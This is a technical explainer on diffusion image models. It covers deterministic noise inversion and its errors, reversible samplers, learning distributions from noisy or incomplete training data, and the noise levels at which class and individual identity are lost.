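Many image-editing programs can recover a photograph from noise because they produce the noise by deterministic inversion instead of adding random noise. They turn the photograph into noise, change the text prompt and generate an edited version that keeps the photograph's layout. If the prompt is unchanged, they reproduce the photograph itself, often with only slight damage.

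Random noise spreads a distribution out because more points leave a crowded region than enter it. A smooth drift away from crowded regions can have the same effect. Noise of strength g moves probability at the rate −½g²∇p. A drift with velocity −½g²∇log p moves the density p at p times that velocity, which is the same rate. Song and colleagues replace the noise in the forward process with this drift and call the result the probability-flow ODE (an ordinary differential equation, one with no random term):

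dx/dt = −½β(t) [x + ∇log p_t(x)]

At every noise level, the ODE produces the same distribution of images as the forward process. *Conditional Flow Models for Offline Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places the two in a larger family of processes, which can add any amount of noise as long as a matching drift along the score compensates for it. They all have the same density at each time, but their joint distributions over whole paths may differ.

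For the Gaussian value with variance one, the score is −x, so the bracketed term in the ODE is zero and the value doesn't change. A value of 1.3 is still 1.3 at the highest noise level, whereas the forward process would have replaced it with a random number. A histogram of the final values would look the same for both methods, but the forward process's values are unrelated to the originals.

Noise that looks random may or may not encode an image, depending on how it was produced. Solutions of the ODE that start at different images never meet, so each noise vector leads back to one image. This is consistent with the data processing inequality. The inequality limits what can be learned from the output of the forward process, whereas an editing program computes its noise vector from the clean image.

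A deterministic sampler would not have helped the forum user either. It returns the image encoded by whatever noise it is given, including noise from the forward process. For a fully noised input, that image is a draw from the data distribution, independent of the original, so its expected error is again 2 tr Σ.

Song and colleagues describe the ODE's code as "uniquely identifiable". The forward process has no trainable parameters, so with perfect scores the data distribution alone determines each image's code, and two separately trained networks should produce the same one. With real networks and finite steps, the ODE matches the random process only approximately. They compared the samplers on CIFAR-10 using Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better). With 1,000 steps, the deterministic sampler scored 3.59 and the random sampler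 3.24. With a schedule that keeps the signal at full strength and lets the noise grow, the gap was much wider, at 15.41 against 4.98.

The most common way to follow the ODE is the sampler from *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020), or DDIM. It splits the current image into an estimated clean image and estimated noise, then mixes them again with slightly less noise:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} x̂₀(x_t) + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1}) ε̂(x_t)

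At an SNR of zero, the clean estimate is μ and the noise estimate is x_t. The network can't use the noise to predict the image at this step, but the sampler carries the whole noise vector over to the next step, where it starts to affect the image. A noise vector can therefore determine the final image even though the network's first clean estimate is the same for every noise vector.

Deterministic inversion runs the formula in reverse, from x_{t−1} up to x_t. An exact inverse needs the network's output at x_t, which is still unknown, so standard DDIM inversion uses the output at x_{t−1} instead. *The Causal Round Trip* (2025) proves that one step up and one step back leave an error proportional to the square of the step size. Halving the step size quarters the error per step but doubles the number of steps, so the total error should roughly halve, as long as nothing amplifies the errors along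 the way.

*Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (DDIM) reports that the error from encoding and decoding the CIFAR-10 test images fell as the number of steps rose. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports visible smoothing in the decoded images when only 20 steps were used.

### How a small error can change the image

In one dimension the ODE has a simple solution. Paths cannot cross, so the map from data to noise keeps values in order, and the value at the 30th percentile of the data goes to the 30th percentile of the noise. If F(x) is the fraction of the data below x and Φ is the same function for standard Gaussian noise, then

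z = Φ⁻¹(F(x))

Suppose half of the data come from a Gaussian centered at −1 and half from a Gaussian centered at +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The table shows the effect of an inversion error of 0.06 in z, which is 6% of the noise's standard deviation.

| Original value x | Correct code z | Value decoded from z + 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | −0.674 | −0.98 |
| −0.75 | −0.200 | −0.70 |
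| −0.50 | −0.029 | +0.51 |

The first two values come back nearly unchanged, but the third lands in the other bump. The sign of z determines the bump, and z is so close to zero for a value near the gap that a tiny error changes its sign. An error of this size and direction moves about 2.4% of the data into the other bump, so the average reconstruction can look good while a few fail completely.

Differentiating the map gives the factor by which decoding multiplies a very small error:

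dx/dz = φ(z)/p(x)

where φ is the density of the noise and p the density of the data. The factor is 0.4 at the centre of a bump, where decoding shrinks errors, and about 745 in the middle of the gap. If the bumps narrow to a standard deviation of 0.2, it rises to about 54,000. The map has an exact inverse throughout, but near the gap only a very precise code will return the original.

Another simple case is Gaussian data in many dimensions with mean zero. The ODE multiplies each wave pattern in the noise by √λ_k, the standard deviation of that pattern in the data, so the picture's coarse patterns keep the signs they had in the noise. Fine patterns have a tiny λ_k, so even a large error in their part of the noise is invisible in the picture. Inversion divides by √λ_k, which turns a small error in the picture's fine detail into a large error in the noise.

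### Does inversion find the original noise?

A photograph from a camera has no true starting noise to compare with the noise recovered by inversion, so Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) used generated images in *There and Back Again*. They generated images from random noise with a DDIM sampler, inverted them, and compared the recovered noise with the original noise.

True noise has no structure, so neighbouring pixels should be uncorrelated. The researchers measured the correlations between pixels in small patches and averaged the 20 strongest. Even true noise scores slightly above zero, because the average includes only the strongest chance correlations. For each of 2,000 images, they also looked for the noise field closest to it in plain pixel distance. Random guessing would find the right noise field 0.05% of the time. The table gives results for 100 sampling steps. The first three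 models work directly on pixels and the last two on a compressed version of the image.

| Model | Correlation, true noise | Correlation, inverted noise | Images matched to true noise | Images matched to inverted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 0.039 | 0.382 | 98.9% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 0.039 | 0.126 | 100% | 8.6% |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 0.039 | 0.161 | 100% | 4.1% |
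| Celebrity faces, compressed | 0.039 | 0.045 | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, compressed | 0.041 | 0.103 | 100% | 99.5% |

Even a crude pixel comparison can match a deterministic sampler's images to their true starting noise almost perfectly. Fully noised images from the forward process would match their originals no better than chance. The Gaussian case would suggest that the starting noise leaves a trace in the deterministic sampler's images, since the coarse patterns keep their signs.

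Inverted noise may still contain information about the image even though matching the two by pixel distance fails in the pixel models. In the CIFAR-10 model, the inverted noise had a standard deviation between 0.34 and 0.46 instead of 1. If the standard deviation also varies from image to image, the noise fields with the lowest values will be closest to almost any picture and account for most of the matches, which makes pixel distance a poor test.

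The errors were largest in plain areas such as sky, and most of them arose early. In the 64 by 64 ImageNet model, the first 10% of the inversion steps produced 61% of the total error in these areas. The image is almost clean at those steps, and the network has to supply noise for regions with almost no variation. This is the same division by a tiny √λ_k, although real networks add errors of their own.

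Staniszewski and colleagues then replaced the first steps of the inversion with random noise. In DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model that works on pixels, replacing 4% of the steps cut the correlation from 0.64 to 0.05, the level of true noise. The average reconstruction error stayed at 0.07, but rose to 0.10 when they replaced 20%. The error rose more in the compressed ImageNet model, from 0.05 to 0.07 at 4% and to 0.15 at 20%.

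The random steps in the forward process permanently lose information, which causes these errors. The errors are small at first because early noise hides very little of the image. On the linear schedule, the SNR is still about 50 after 4% of the steps.

Recovering the original noise and reconstructing the image are separate goals. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) compared DDIM inversion with fixed-point methods, which repeat each inversion step until the x_t given to the network matches the x_t computed from its output. The fixed-point methods reconstructed the image more accurately than the DDIM-type methods but recovered the starting noise less accurately. This is possible when the decoder shrinks most errors, because many slightly wrong noise vectors then decode to nearly the same image. The paper's own method improved on DDIM inversion in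 both noise recovery and image reconstruction.

The difference matters for image editing. When Staniszewski and colleagues changed the prompt in DeepFloyd IF, images made from inverted noise stayed closer to the source image and followed the new prompt less well than images made from true noise. Traces of the source image in the inverted noise interfered with the edit.

### Instability in large image generators

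Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Instability in Diffusion ODEs*, looked for the two-bump problem in released models. They inverted 100 everyday photographs with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and regenerated them, using 500 steps in each direction. They also added a small disturbance to each inverted noise vector, generated the image again and divided the change in the image by the size of the disturbance. They call this ratio the instability coefficient. Photographs with a higher coefficient had larger reconstruction errors.

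A coarse numerical method alone could have caused the errors, so the researchers repeated the test with a more accurate solver on two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and on FLUX, a generator from Black Forest Labs. The relationship held in all three models. For the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3.5, the fitted error rises from about 0.04 at a coefficient of 200 to 0.18 at 1,200.

For the large version, instability seems to explain only part of the error. With no instability (a coefficient of zero), the fitted line still predicts an error of 0.18, about four-fifths of what it predicts at a coefficient of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of error may contribute.

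They also prove that instability becomes almost certain as the number of pixels grows without limit. The argument is the many-dimensional version of dx/dz = φ(z)/p(x). The ODE conserves probability, so it stretches a small region of noise over a large region of images wherever the model assigns images a low density.

The proof makes strong assumptions. The images to be reconstructed can be anything, including images that look like static, while the model generates only small neighbourhoods around a fixed number of training images. Under these assumptions, a photograph from outside those neighbourhoods almost always falls in a gap. A model that generalises well would have fewer gaps near real photographs. The theorem also gives no rate, so it can't be used to calculate the risk for an image of ordinary size.

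### Samplers that invert exactly

A different sampler can eliminate the step-by-step inversion error. *Stable and Near-Reversible Diffusion ODE Solvers for Image Editing* (2026) describes several, including BDIA and BELM from 2024 and Rex from 2026. The two-step form of BELM computes each image from the previous two and evaluates the network only at the middle one of the three. The middle image is known in both directions, so the program can solve the same linear equation for either neighbour. *The Causal Round Trip* proves that full upward and downward runs of BELM are exact inverses for any fixed network.

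Reversible samplers can also save a lot of computation. In *Contrastive Diffusion Alignment* (2025), a version of Rex with 8 steps reconstructed images about as well as DDIM with 1,000. Both came close to the limit set by the autoencoder, which compresses images before diffusion and expands them afterwards. Inversion error was negligible on those images, but Zhang and colleagues found failures in Stable Diffusion 3.5, so how much the error matters depends on the model and the images.

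An exact inverse of the sampler may not solve the ODE accurately. It is guaranteed to recover the original image only when the network, prompt and noise vector are unchanged. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that, with such methods, small changes to the noise vector, like those made in editing, can substantially alter the reconstruction.

A random process can also be inverted if the program keeps a record. *DICE* (He, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that add noise to a photograph and save whatever the sampler would need at each step to follow the path back. CycleDiffusion and DDPM Inversion do this for ordinary image models by storing the noise. *DICE* extends the idea to models that generate images or text by filling in masked tokens and have no ODE to follow. Its method masks part of the data, uses the network to predict the original and stores the difference between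 the prediction and the truth. Adding these differences back during generation returns the original tokens exactly. When generation starts from a fully masked input, all the information specific to the original comes from the stored differences.

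## Learning a distribution from signals that cannot be recovered one by one

No one can recover a photograph from an input that is almost pure noise, but a developer can still train a denoiser on such inputs, using the original photographs as targets. At high noise, nearly indistinguishable inputs have very different targets, such as a dog, a beach or a plate of food. The network cannot match all of them, so it learns their mean. In this way it learns something about the whole collection, even though it gets the individual examples wrong.

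Take data that contain only the values +1 and −1, with 60% of them +1, and add noise with a standard deviation of 10. From pairs of clean and noisy values, a network would learn the posterior mean, which for a noisy value y is

E[x₀ | y] = tanh(y/100 + 0.203)

The constant 0.203 is half the logarithm of the 60-to-40 odds. At y = 0 the formula gives 0.2, though no clean value is 0.2. The clean values can average 0.2 only if 60% of them are +1 and 40% are −1, so the network has learned these proportions.

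### From posterior means to the distribution

The same averaging lets a network learn the score, by a method called denoising score matching. Daras, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Ambient Diffusion*, credit the underlying result to Vincent, who published it in 2011. The noisy versions of a single known original have a simple score:

∇log p(x_t | x₀) = −(x_t − √ᾱ_t x₀)/(1−ᾱ_t) = −ε/√(1−ᾱ_t)

A network trained with a squared-error loss to predict this quantity from x_t alone learns the average of that quantity over the posterior. By Tweedie's formula, this average is the score of the whole noisy distribution.

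The scores in turn determine the distribution. Two densities with the same score can differ only by a constant factor, and that factor must be one because every density integrates to one. The score at each noise level therefore determines the density of noisy images at that level, and this density approaches that of clean images as the noise shrinks to zero.

Kong and colleagues give an explicit formula for continuous data with d dimensions:

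−ln p(x₀) = (d/2) ln(2πe) − ½ ∫₀^∞ [ d/(1+γ) − mmse(x₀, γ) ] dγ

The term d/(1+γ) is the MMSE for standard Gaussian data, so the formula compares the difficulty of denoising x₀ with that of denoising Gaussian data. For data of unit variance, the average difference is small at both ends of the SNR range. Most of the difference between photographs and Gaussian data therefore comes from intermediate noise levels.

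### A loss that cannot reach zero

At γ = 0.0001, the MMSE for a Gaussian value of unit variance is 0.9999, and a network that always returns the mean has an error of 1. Training can therefore lower the loss by only 0.0001 from that of the constant prediction. If the network predicts the noise instead, the minimum error is about 0.0001. Both minimum errors describe the same function, although the first looks like total failure and the second like near perfection.

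Only the excess over the floor shows how well a network has learned. To measure it, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, treated the training set as the entire distribution. The posterior mean is then a weighted average of training images, which a computer can calculate, and the floor is

E‖x₀‖² − E‖E[x₀|x_t]‖²

On CIFAR-10 and two datasets of 64 by 64 images, the floor stayed close to zero up to a critical noise level, then rose quickly and levelled off at the variance of the data. The critical level was lowest for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels and start to overlap under weaker noise.

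The researchers compared the losses of several common types of diffusion model with this floor. Most had a large excess over the floor at intermediate noise, with SNRs between about 55 and 0.02. Models that predict the noise also had a large excess at the highest noise levels, where converting their output into an image estimate magnifies errors. A training schedule based on the excess improved the Fréchet inception distance (FID) of EDM, a widely used model design, from 2.44 to 2.25 on ImageNet. In models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the excess followed a power law in training compute more closely than the raw loss did.

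This floor applies only to the training set, and the floor for photographs in general is higher wherever a network could do better by memorising. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that reached their floor might be overfitted. Near the critical noise level, the models with a larger excess generated better images. The researchers attribute this to a trade-off between noise levels, but less memorisation could also contribute.

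### Where the content of a generated image comes from

When generation starts at an SNR of zero, the input contains no original image to recover. The network uses what it has learned about images in general, and the random draws determine which image it generates.

The information formulas show how much of the output the draws have determined at each stage. Backward paths have the same distribution as forward paths, so a half-finished image carries as much information about the final output as a noisy photograph at the same γ carries about its original. For the 256 by 256 greyscale pictures, the draws have determined only about 350 bits of the output when γ reaches 0.01, mainly in the broad areas of light and dark, but 15,000 bits when γ reaches 1.

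The denoiser's estimates also follow a rule along the way. Each estimate equals the average of the estimates that the sampler could reach at any later, less noisy step:

E[x₀ | x_t] = E[ E[x₀ | x_s] | x_t ] for s < t

With the ±1 data, the estimate starts at 0.2. The first random draws might move it to 0.21 or 0.19, and later ones push it further, until it reaches +1 or −1. Because the average across runs stays at 0.2, 60% of runs must end at +1. The network determines that percentage, but how each run ends depends on the draws.

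With a deterministic sampler, only the starting noise is random. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Consistency in Diffusion Models*, gave the same starting noise to networks with different architectures and training procedures. Networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 pictures often generated nearly identical images. With small training sets, the images matched because the networks all reproduced training pictures, but with large ones, the networks generated matching new pictures too. Generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, two older types of image generator, did not produce matching images. This supports the prediction by Song and colleagues that the data distribution alone determines which image each noise vector produces.

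### Learning from noisy samples alone

Some fields have no clean originals to train on. For example, the quality of a magnetic resonance scan depends on how long the patient stays in the scanner, and no telescope can take a complete picture of a black hole.

Suppose a researcher has a million values, each +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, and does not know the share p of +1s. Guessing each clean value from the sign of the noisy one is right about 54% of the time, the probability that the noise does not change the sign. The share is much easier to estimate. The noise averages out to zero, so the mean of the noisy values estimates the mean of the clean ones, which is 2p − 1. The noisy values have a standard deviation of about 10, so the mean of a million has a standard error of about 0.01. The resulting estimate of p has half that standard error, about 0.005, or half a percentage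 point.

Pooling works because every value is evidence about the same share. It hardly helps recover the individual signs, because they are independent. Once the researcher knows the share is 60%, always guessing +1 is right 60% of the time, and the best rule that also uses the noisy value is right 60.1% of the time.

The example is easy because only one number is unknown. It is harder to tell whether the clean values are split equally between +1 and −1 or follow a bell curve with the same mean and variance. After noise is added, the lowest moment that differs between the two distributions is the fourth, the average of y⁴. Detecting this difference at two standard errors would take about 2.5 billion noisy values.

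The characteristic function explains both results. For a variable x it is φ_x(u), the average of e^{iux}, and it splits a distribution into waves in the way that a Fourier transform splits a sound into pitches. Large values of u correspond to fine detail. Adding independent variables multiplies their characteristic functions, so for y = x + σε

φ_y(u) = φ_x(u) · exp(−σ²u²/2)

The Gaussian factor is known and never zero, so dividing by it recovers φ_x, which determines the distribution of clean values. Statisticians call this deconvolution. It follows that different clean distributions lead to different noisy ones at any noise level that leaves some signal.

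Fully noised inputs are the exception, because σ = 1/√γ grows without limit as γ goes to zero. The factor then vanishes everywhere except at u = 0, where every distribution has the value 1. Fully noised images therefore carry no information about the collection they came from, however many there are.

An estimate of φ_y(u) from n noisy values has an error of about 1/√n. Even with some signal left, dividing by the Gaussian factor multiplies this error by exp(σ²u²/2). The table shows how many noisy values are needed to reduce the final error to 0.1, on a scale where φ_x is at most 1.

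| Wavelength of the detail ÷ standard deviation of the noise | Error multiplied by | Noisy values needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | 1.6 | 270 |
| 3.1 | 7.4 | 5,500 |
| 2.1 | 90 | 810,000 |
| 1.6 | 3,000 | 890 million |
| 1.3 | 270,000 | 7 trillion |

In 1988 Carroll and Hall proved that, with Gaussian noise, no method can estimate every density with s bounded derivatives from n noisy samples at a rate faster than (ln n)^(−s/2). Fan (1991), in *On the Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Deconvolution Problems*, showed that estimation gets harder as the noise distribution gets smoother. With Laplace noise, which is less smooth than Gaussian noise, the best rates are powers of n instead of ln n.

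Lu, Wu and Yu (2025), in *Stochastic Forward–Backward Deconvolution*, apply this theory to diffusion models. For one-dimensional data, the best achievable squared error in the density falls as 1/(ln n)² with noisy samples and as n^(−4/5) with clean ones. Cutting the error to a quarter takes 5.7 times as many clean samples, but it requires squaring the number of noisy ones, for example from a million to a trillion. Lu and colleagues conclude that training a good model on noisy images alone is "nearly impossible". But these rates are for the worst case, when only the smoothness of the density is known. The ±1 example avoids them because its structure is simple. Photographs have structure too, though nobody knows how much it helps.

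### Training on corrupted images

Daras and colleagues test how well this works on real images. *Ambient Diffusion* covers images with missing pixels instead of Gaussian noise. The training program deletes 10% of the remaining pixels, gives the network the rest, and measures its error on all the pixels that were visible before this deletion. The network cannot distinguish a pixel that was always missing from one the program deleted, so it has to predict every pixel well.

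On celebrity faces, the FID rose from 3.26 with complete training images to 11.19 with 80% of the pixels missing and 25.53 with 90% missing. It rose much faster on CIFAR-10, from 1.85 to 11.70 with only 20% missing. Some of the increase may come from the sampler, which uses only an approximation of the posterior mean. Daras and colleagues also fine-tuned DeepFloyd IF on 3,000 faces. The model often generated near-copies of the training faces when they were intact, but the researchers never saw one when 80% of the pixels were removed.

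Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis (2024), in *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie*, deal with Gaussian noise. Suppose that each training image x_n already has noise of standard deviation σ_n. The program adds more, up to a total of σ_t, and leaves the signal at full strength. A network can learn to estimate the added noise, since the program knows what it added. On average, the old and new noise contribute to the total in proportion to their variances. If the added noise has three quarters of the variance, the best estimate of all the noise is 4/3 times the best estimate of the added part. Subtracting it gives the posterior mean of a clean image that nobody has seen:

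E[x₀ | x_t] = x_t − σ_t²/(σ_t² − σ_n²) · (x_t − E[x_n | x_t])

This works only at noise levels above σ_n. For lower levels, the method uses the rule that each estimate should equal the average of those made later in sampling. Training runs the sampler for a short step and penalises the network when its estimates do not satisfy this rule. If the estimates above σ_n are perfect, only the correct estimates below it satisfy the rule.

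The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on noisy faces in this way. As long as the SNR was at least about 0.4, the FID stayed comparable to that of a model fine-tuned on clean faces. Without the rule, the generated faces became blurrier as the training noise increased, because the model was generating posterior means. But Stable Diffusion XL had already learned from many other images, so the experiment does not show that noisy images are enough on their own.

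In *How much is a noisy image worth?*, Daras, Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis (2024) trained more than 80 models from scratch. The table gives the models' FID scores for noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. This noise level is mild, roughly that of step 60 of the linear schedule.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 1.99 | 2.40 | 1.41 |
| All noisy | 11.93 | 12.97 | 5.32 |
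| Only a clean 10% of the collection | 17.30 | 11.92 | 10.57 |
| 10% clean and 90% noisy | 2.81 | 2.75 | 1.68 |

Training on noisy images alone made the results considerably worse, even though each image was still easy to recognise. The decline was smallest on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, far more than the other two datasets. Adding a few clean images reversed most of the decline. On CIFAR-10, using just 1% clean images lowered the score to 3.53, where lower is better.

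The mixture works because noisy and clean images train the denoiser over different ranges of noise levels. The noisy images are useful only above their own noise level, where the network learns broad structure. The clean images are also useful at lower levels, where it learns fine texture. FID is less sensitive to errors in texture than to errors in structure, as Daras and colleagues point out, so the scores may understate how much texture a model trained on the mixture misses.

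Their theory for data made up of k clusters shows the same division. A sample with σ times as much noise as a clean one counts as 1/σ⁴ of a clean sample for finding the few directions in which the clusters differ, but only 1/σ^(4k−2) for locating the clusters within those directions. With ten clusters and twice the noise, these weights are 1/16 and about 1 in 275 billion. The experiments suggest a much smaller loss. As long as at least 10% of the images were clean, between 1.5 and 1.75 noisy images at σ = 0.2 could replace one clean image.

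Lu and colleagues also start with a small clean set, but use it differently. They train a model on the clean images, use it to draw a posterior sample for each noisy image, retrain the model on those samples, and repeat. On CIFAR-10, their FID was 6.31 with 4% clean images and 3.58 with 10%.

Later work goes beyond added noise. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025) covers training on low-quality data more generally, *Ambient Dataloops* (2026) covers refining datasets, and *Ambient Discrete Diffusion* (2026) covers discrete data. The subtitle of the last, "Using the Wrong Data at the Right Time", describes the principle well. Adding noise can only make two distributions more alike, so a network that would learn the wrong texture from a blurred photograph at low noise can still learn usefully from it at high noise.

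### Realistic detail that was not in the original

The difference between learning a distribution and recovering an individual matters most in image restoration, where the user wants one particular picture back. In 2018 Blau and Michaeli proved that restoration methods face a perception-distortion trade-off. Distortion is the average distance between the output and the original. Perceptual quality is how closely the outputs as a group match the distribution of real images, whether or not each matches its original. Beyond a certain point, a method can improve one only by making the other worse. The trade-off also holds for distortion measures other than squared error, although it is milder for some than for others.

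For a single Gaussian value with variance one, for example, the posterior mean has the smallest mean squared error, but its outputs vary less than real data. Multiplying it by a constant that brings the variance back to one makes the outputs realistic. Drawing a posterior sample also gives realistic outputs, but with twice the mean squared error of the posterior mean.

| Output | Squared error at γ = 1 | Squared error at γ = 0.01 |
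|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Posterior mean, stretched to variance 1 | 0.59 | 1.80 |
| Posterior sample | 1.00 | 1.98 |

At γ = 1, stretching makes the output realistic with little extra error. At γ = 0.01, the posterior mean hardly varies, so stretching it to the signal's full spread mostly magnifies noise. The result has the right distribution but a correlation of only 0.1 with the original.

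Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis added heavy noise to compressed versions of images from LAION, a large collection gathered from the web, and restored them with Stable Diffusion XL. The model's single-pass estimates were very blurry, but some of its posterior samples were sharp and almost identical to the originals. The researchers take this as evidence that the model had memorised those images, since the noisy inputs seemed to contain too little information to determine such detail. If the model had not memorised an image, its samples could be just as sharp but contain incorrect detail.

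One partial check is to draw several samples from the same noisy input. If a detail changes from one sample to the next, the input does not determine it. If the detail stays the same, it may come from the input, but it may also be common to most of the training images, so agreement between samples does not prove that the detail was in the original.

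## The noise levels at which class and individual identity are lost in solvable models

A list of possible originals makes recovery much easier, because the task is then only to choose the right one. It also makes the problem solvable. If n candidates a₁, …, a_n are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives each of them a weight that a computer can calculate:

w_μ ∝ exp( −‖y − √γ a_μ‖²/2 )

Here y is the noisy image, rescaled so that its noise has variance one. After each candidate is multiplied by √γ, the one closest to y gets the most weight.

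In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) used this setting to calculate two noise levels. Below the first, a noisy image can be traced to one particular training example. They call this transition "collapse", because a sampler that starts from pure noise collapses onto that example when it reaches this level. Below the second, which is usually much higher, a noisy image still shows its class, such as horse or car. They call this class transition "speciation".

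### Picking one picture from a list

Suppose the list has n pictures of d pixels each, all pixel values are independent Gaussians with variance one, and the noisy image y came from a₁. The difference between y and a₁ is exactly the noise, whose squared length is about d, so the weight of a₁ is about e^(−d/2).

For a wrong candidate, take one pixel and average the weight over all the values the candidate could have there. The result is exp(−y²/(2(1+γ)))/√(1+γ). Since y² averages 1+γ, the weight over all d pixels comes to about e^(−d/2) · (1+γ)^(−d/2). There are n − 1 wrong candidates, so

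(weight of all wrong candidates) / (weight of the right one) ≈ n (1+γ)^(−d/2)

The right candidate outweighs all the others together as long as

½ ln(1+γ) > (ln n)/d

An average like this can mislead, because a few very rare candidates might account for most of it. Biroli and colleagues deal with the problem by treating the candidates as energy levels in the random-energy model, which comes from the physics of glass. The wrong candidates that matter are those as close to y as the original is, and there are roughly n(1+γ)^(−d/2) of them. There are almost certainly none when this number is far below one, but when it is far above one there are so many that the original can't be picked out.

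The researchers write the result as a time, t_C = ½ ln(1 + σ²/(n^(2/d) − 1)), where σ² is the variance of a pixel and ᾱ_t = e^(−2t). For σ² = 1, this is the condition above. Multiplying both sides of that condition by d puts (d/2) ln(1+γ), the information the noisy image carries about its original, on one side and ln n, the information needed to identify one of n pictures, on the other.

For 50,000 pictures of 3,072 pixel values each, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, (ln n)/d is 0.0035 and the condition holds down to γ ≈ 0.007. The standard deviation of the noise is then about 12 times that of the signal, as it is around step 700 of the linear schedule. No denoiser could restore an unknown picture of this kind, because the posterior mean removes only 0.7% of the variance. However, a program with the list of 50,000 pictures could often find the original and return a perfect copy.

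The threshold rises only from γ ≈ 0.0045 for 1,000 pictures to 0.014 for a billion, so the length of the list matters little. But without a list, every possible picture is a candidate, and some are arbitrarily close to the original, so any noise, however small, makes exact recovery impossible.

### Telling the class

Now suppose there are two classes of 50,000 pictures each. Every pixel has mean +1 in one class and −1 in the other. Within a class, the pixels still vary independently with variance one, so the threshold for identity does not change.

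The class shifts every pixel in the same direction, so pooling the pixels works as it did for a shared brightness and gives

±√(γd) + noise of variance 1+γ

A histogram of this number has two peaks when half the distance between the centres, √(γd), exceeds the standard deviation. That happens when γ is above about 1/d, or 0.0003 for 3,072 pixels. At that threshold, the standard deviation of the noise is 55 times that of a signal with unit variance.

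The table gives the chance of a correct best guess, calculated for pictures of this size.

| γ | Roughly equivalent step | Names the right picture | Names the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 620 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 675 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 0.007 | 700 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 0.003 | 755 | 12% | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 825 | 1% | 96% |
| 0.0003 | 895 | under 0.1% | 83% |
| 0.0001 | 955 | under 0.1% | 71% |

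Between about step 755 and step 825, the class is almost certain but the individual picture is very hard to identify. Neither is lost abruptly. Biroli and colleagues predict sharp thresholds only when d and ln n are both very large, and ln 50,000 is only 10.8. Even in that limit, the class transition has a fixed width on a logarithmic scale of γ, and it looks sharp only relative to the growing range of noise between a clean picture and the threshold.

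For general data, Biroli and colleagues put the class transition at

Λ e^(−2t) = 1

where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, the variance of its strongest pattern. Since e^(−2t) = ᾱ_t, which is nearly equal to γ at high noise, the formula says that the class disappears when the strongest pattern has an SNR of about one. In the two-class example, Λ is d + 1.

The formula gives the time at which noise blurs the strongest pattern in the forward process. The same formula follows from running the process backwards from pure noise, where it marks a change in the shape of log p_t. At very high noise, log p_t has a single peak. Its curvature along the strongest pattern is proportional to −(1 − Λe^(−2t)), which changes sign at the transition, so the peak splits in two. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, and it also happens when a magnet cools through its critical temperature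 and becomes magnetized in one of two directions.

To measure the transition, the researchers run a sampler down to a chosen noise level, make two copies of the unfinished image and complete them with independent noise. At high noise the copies end in the same class half the time, as they would by chance, and at low noise they always do. In the two-class example they agree 77.5% of the time at the transition. The best guess at that noise level is right 84% of the time, and the copies agree less often because each is a random draw from the posterior.

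The value one in the formula is partly a convention, since an equation for the sampler's motion in the same paper gives a threshold at half the γ. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) points out that the transition can be defined either as the noise level at which a classifier can assign a noisy image to its class or as the level at which new peaks appear in the density. These new peaks can appear before the old peak disappears. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), the split of one peak into two equal halves is a special case that depends on symmetry. For a typical mixture, a new peak forms to one side of the existing one.

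Newer proofs don't require the limit of infinitely many pixels. *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem* (2026) gives explicit bounds for a fixed number of dimensions. These bounds depend on the sizes, weights and separation of the classes but not on the dimension. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. They compare the noisy versions of different groups. If noisy cats are almost indistinguishable from noisy dogs but easy to tell from noisy cars, then denoising a noisy cat gives a cat or a dog, in their usual proportions, but hardly ever a car. The same proof covers language models that write one word at a time, where cutting off the end of a story replaces adding noise.

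### Why correlated real images behave differently

Real images are not lists of independent pixels, so the thresholds need a more general form. Biroli and colleagues give one for identity, based on volume. In many dimensions, the noisy versions of one picture lie close to the surface of a ball around it. At low noise, the n balls are separate. Collapse happens at the noise level where their combined volume equals the volume that noisy pictures in general occupy. The logarithm of a typical volume is an entropy, so the condition is

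(entropy of noisy pictures) = (entropy of the noise alone) + ln n

The difference between these entropies is the mutual information I(x₀; x_t) between a noisy picture and its original. By the volume argument, individual identity is therefore preserved as long as this information exceeds ln n, including for correlated and non-Gaussian data.

For Gaussian data, correlation between pixels alone changes the threshold very little. The 256 by 256 greyscale pictures with a 1/f² spectrum carry enough information to identify one of 50,000 down to γ ≈ 0.00035, compared with 0.00033 for the same number of independent pixels. When the noise is this strong, the information depends mainly on the total variance, which is the same in both cases.

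Near-duplicates make a bigger difference. With only two candidates a distance D apart, the best guess is right 84% of the time when √γ D = 2. For two independent pictures with 3,072 pixels of unit variance, D² is about 6,144, so γ can be as low as 0.00065. For two consecutive film frames whose squared distance is only 1% of that, γ has to be 100 times as large for the same accuracy. An average over a whole collection does not reveal such pairs.

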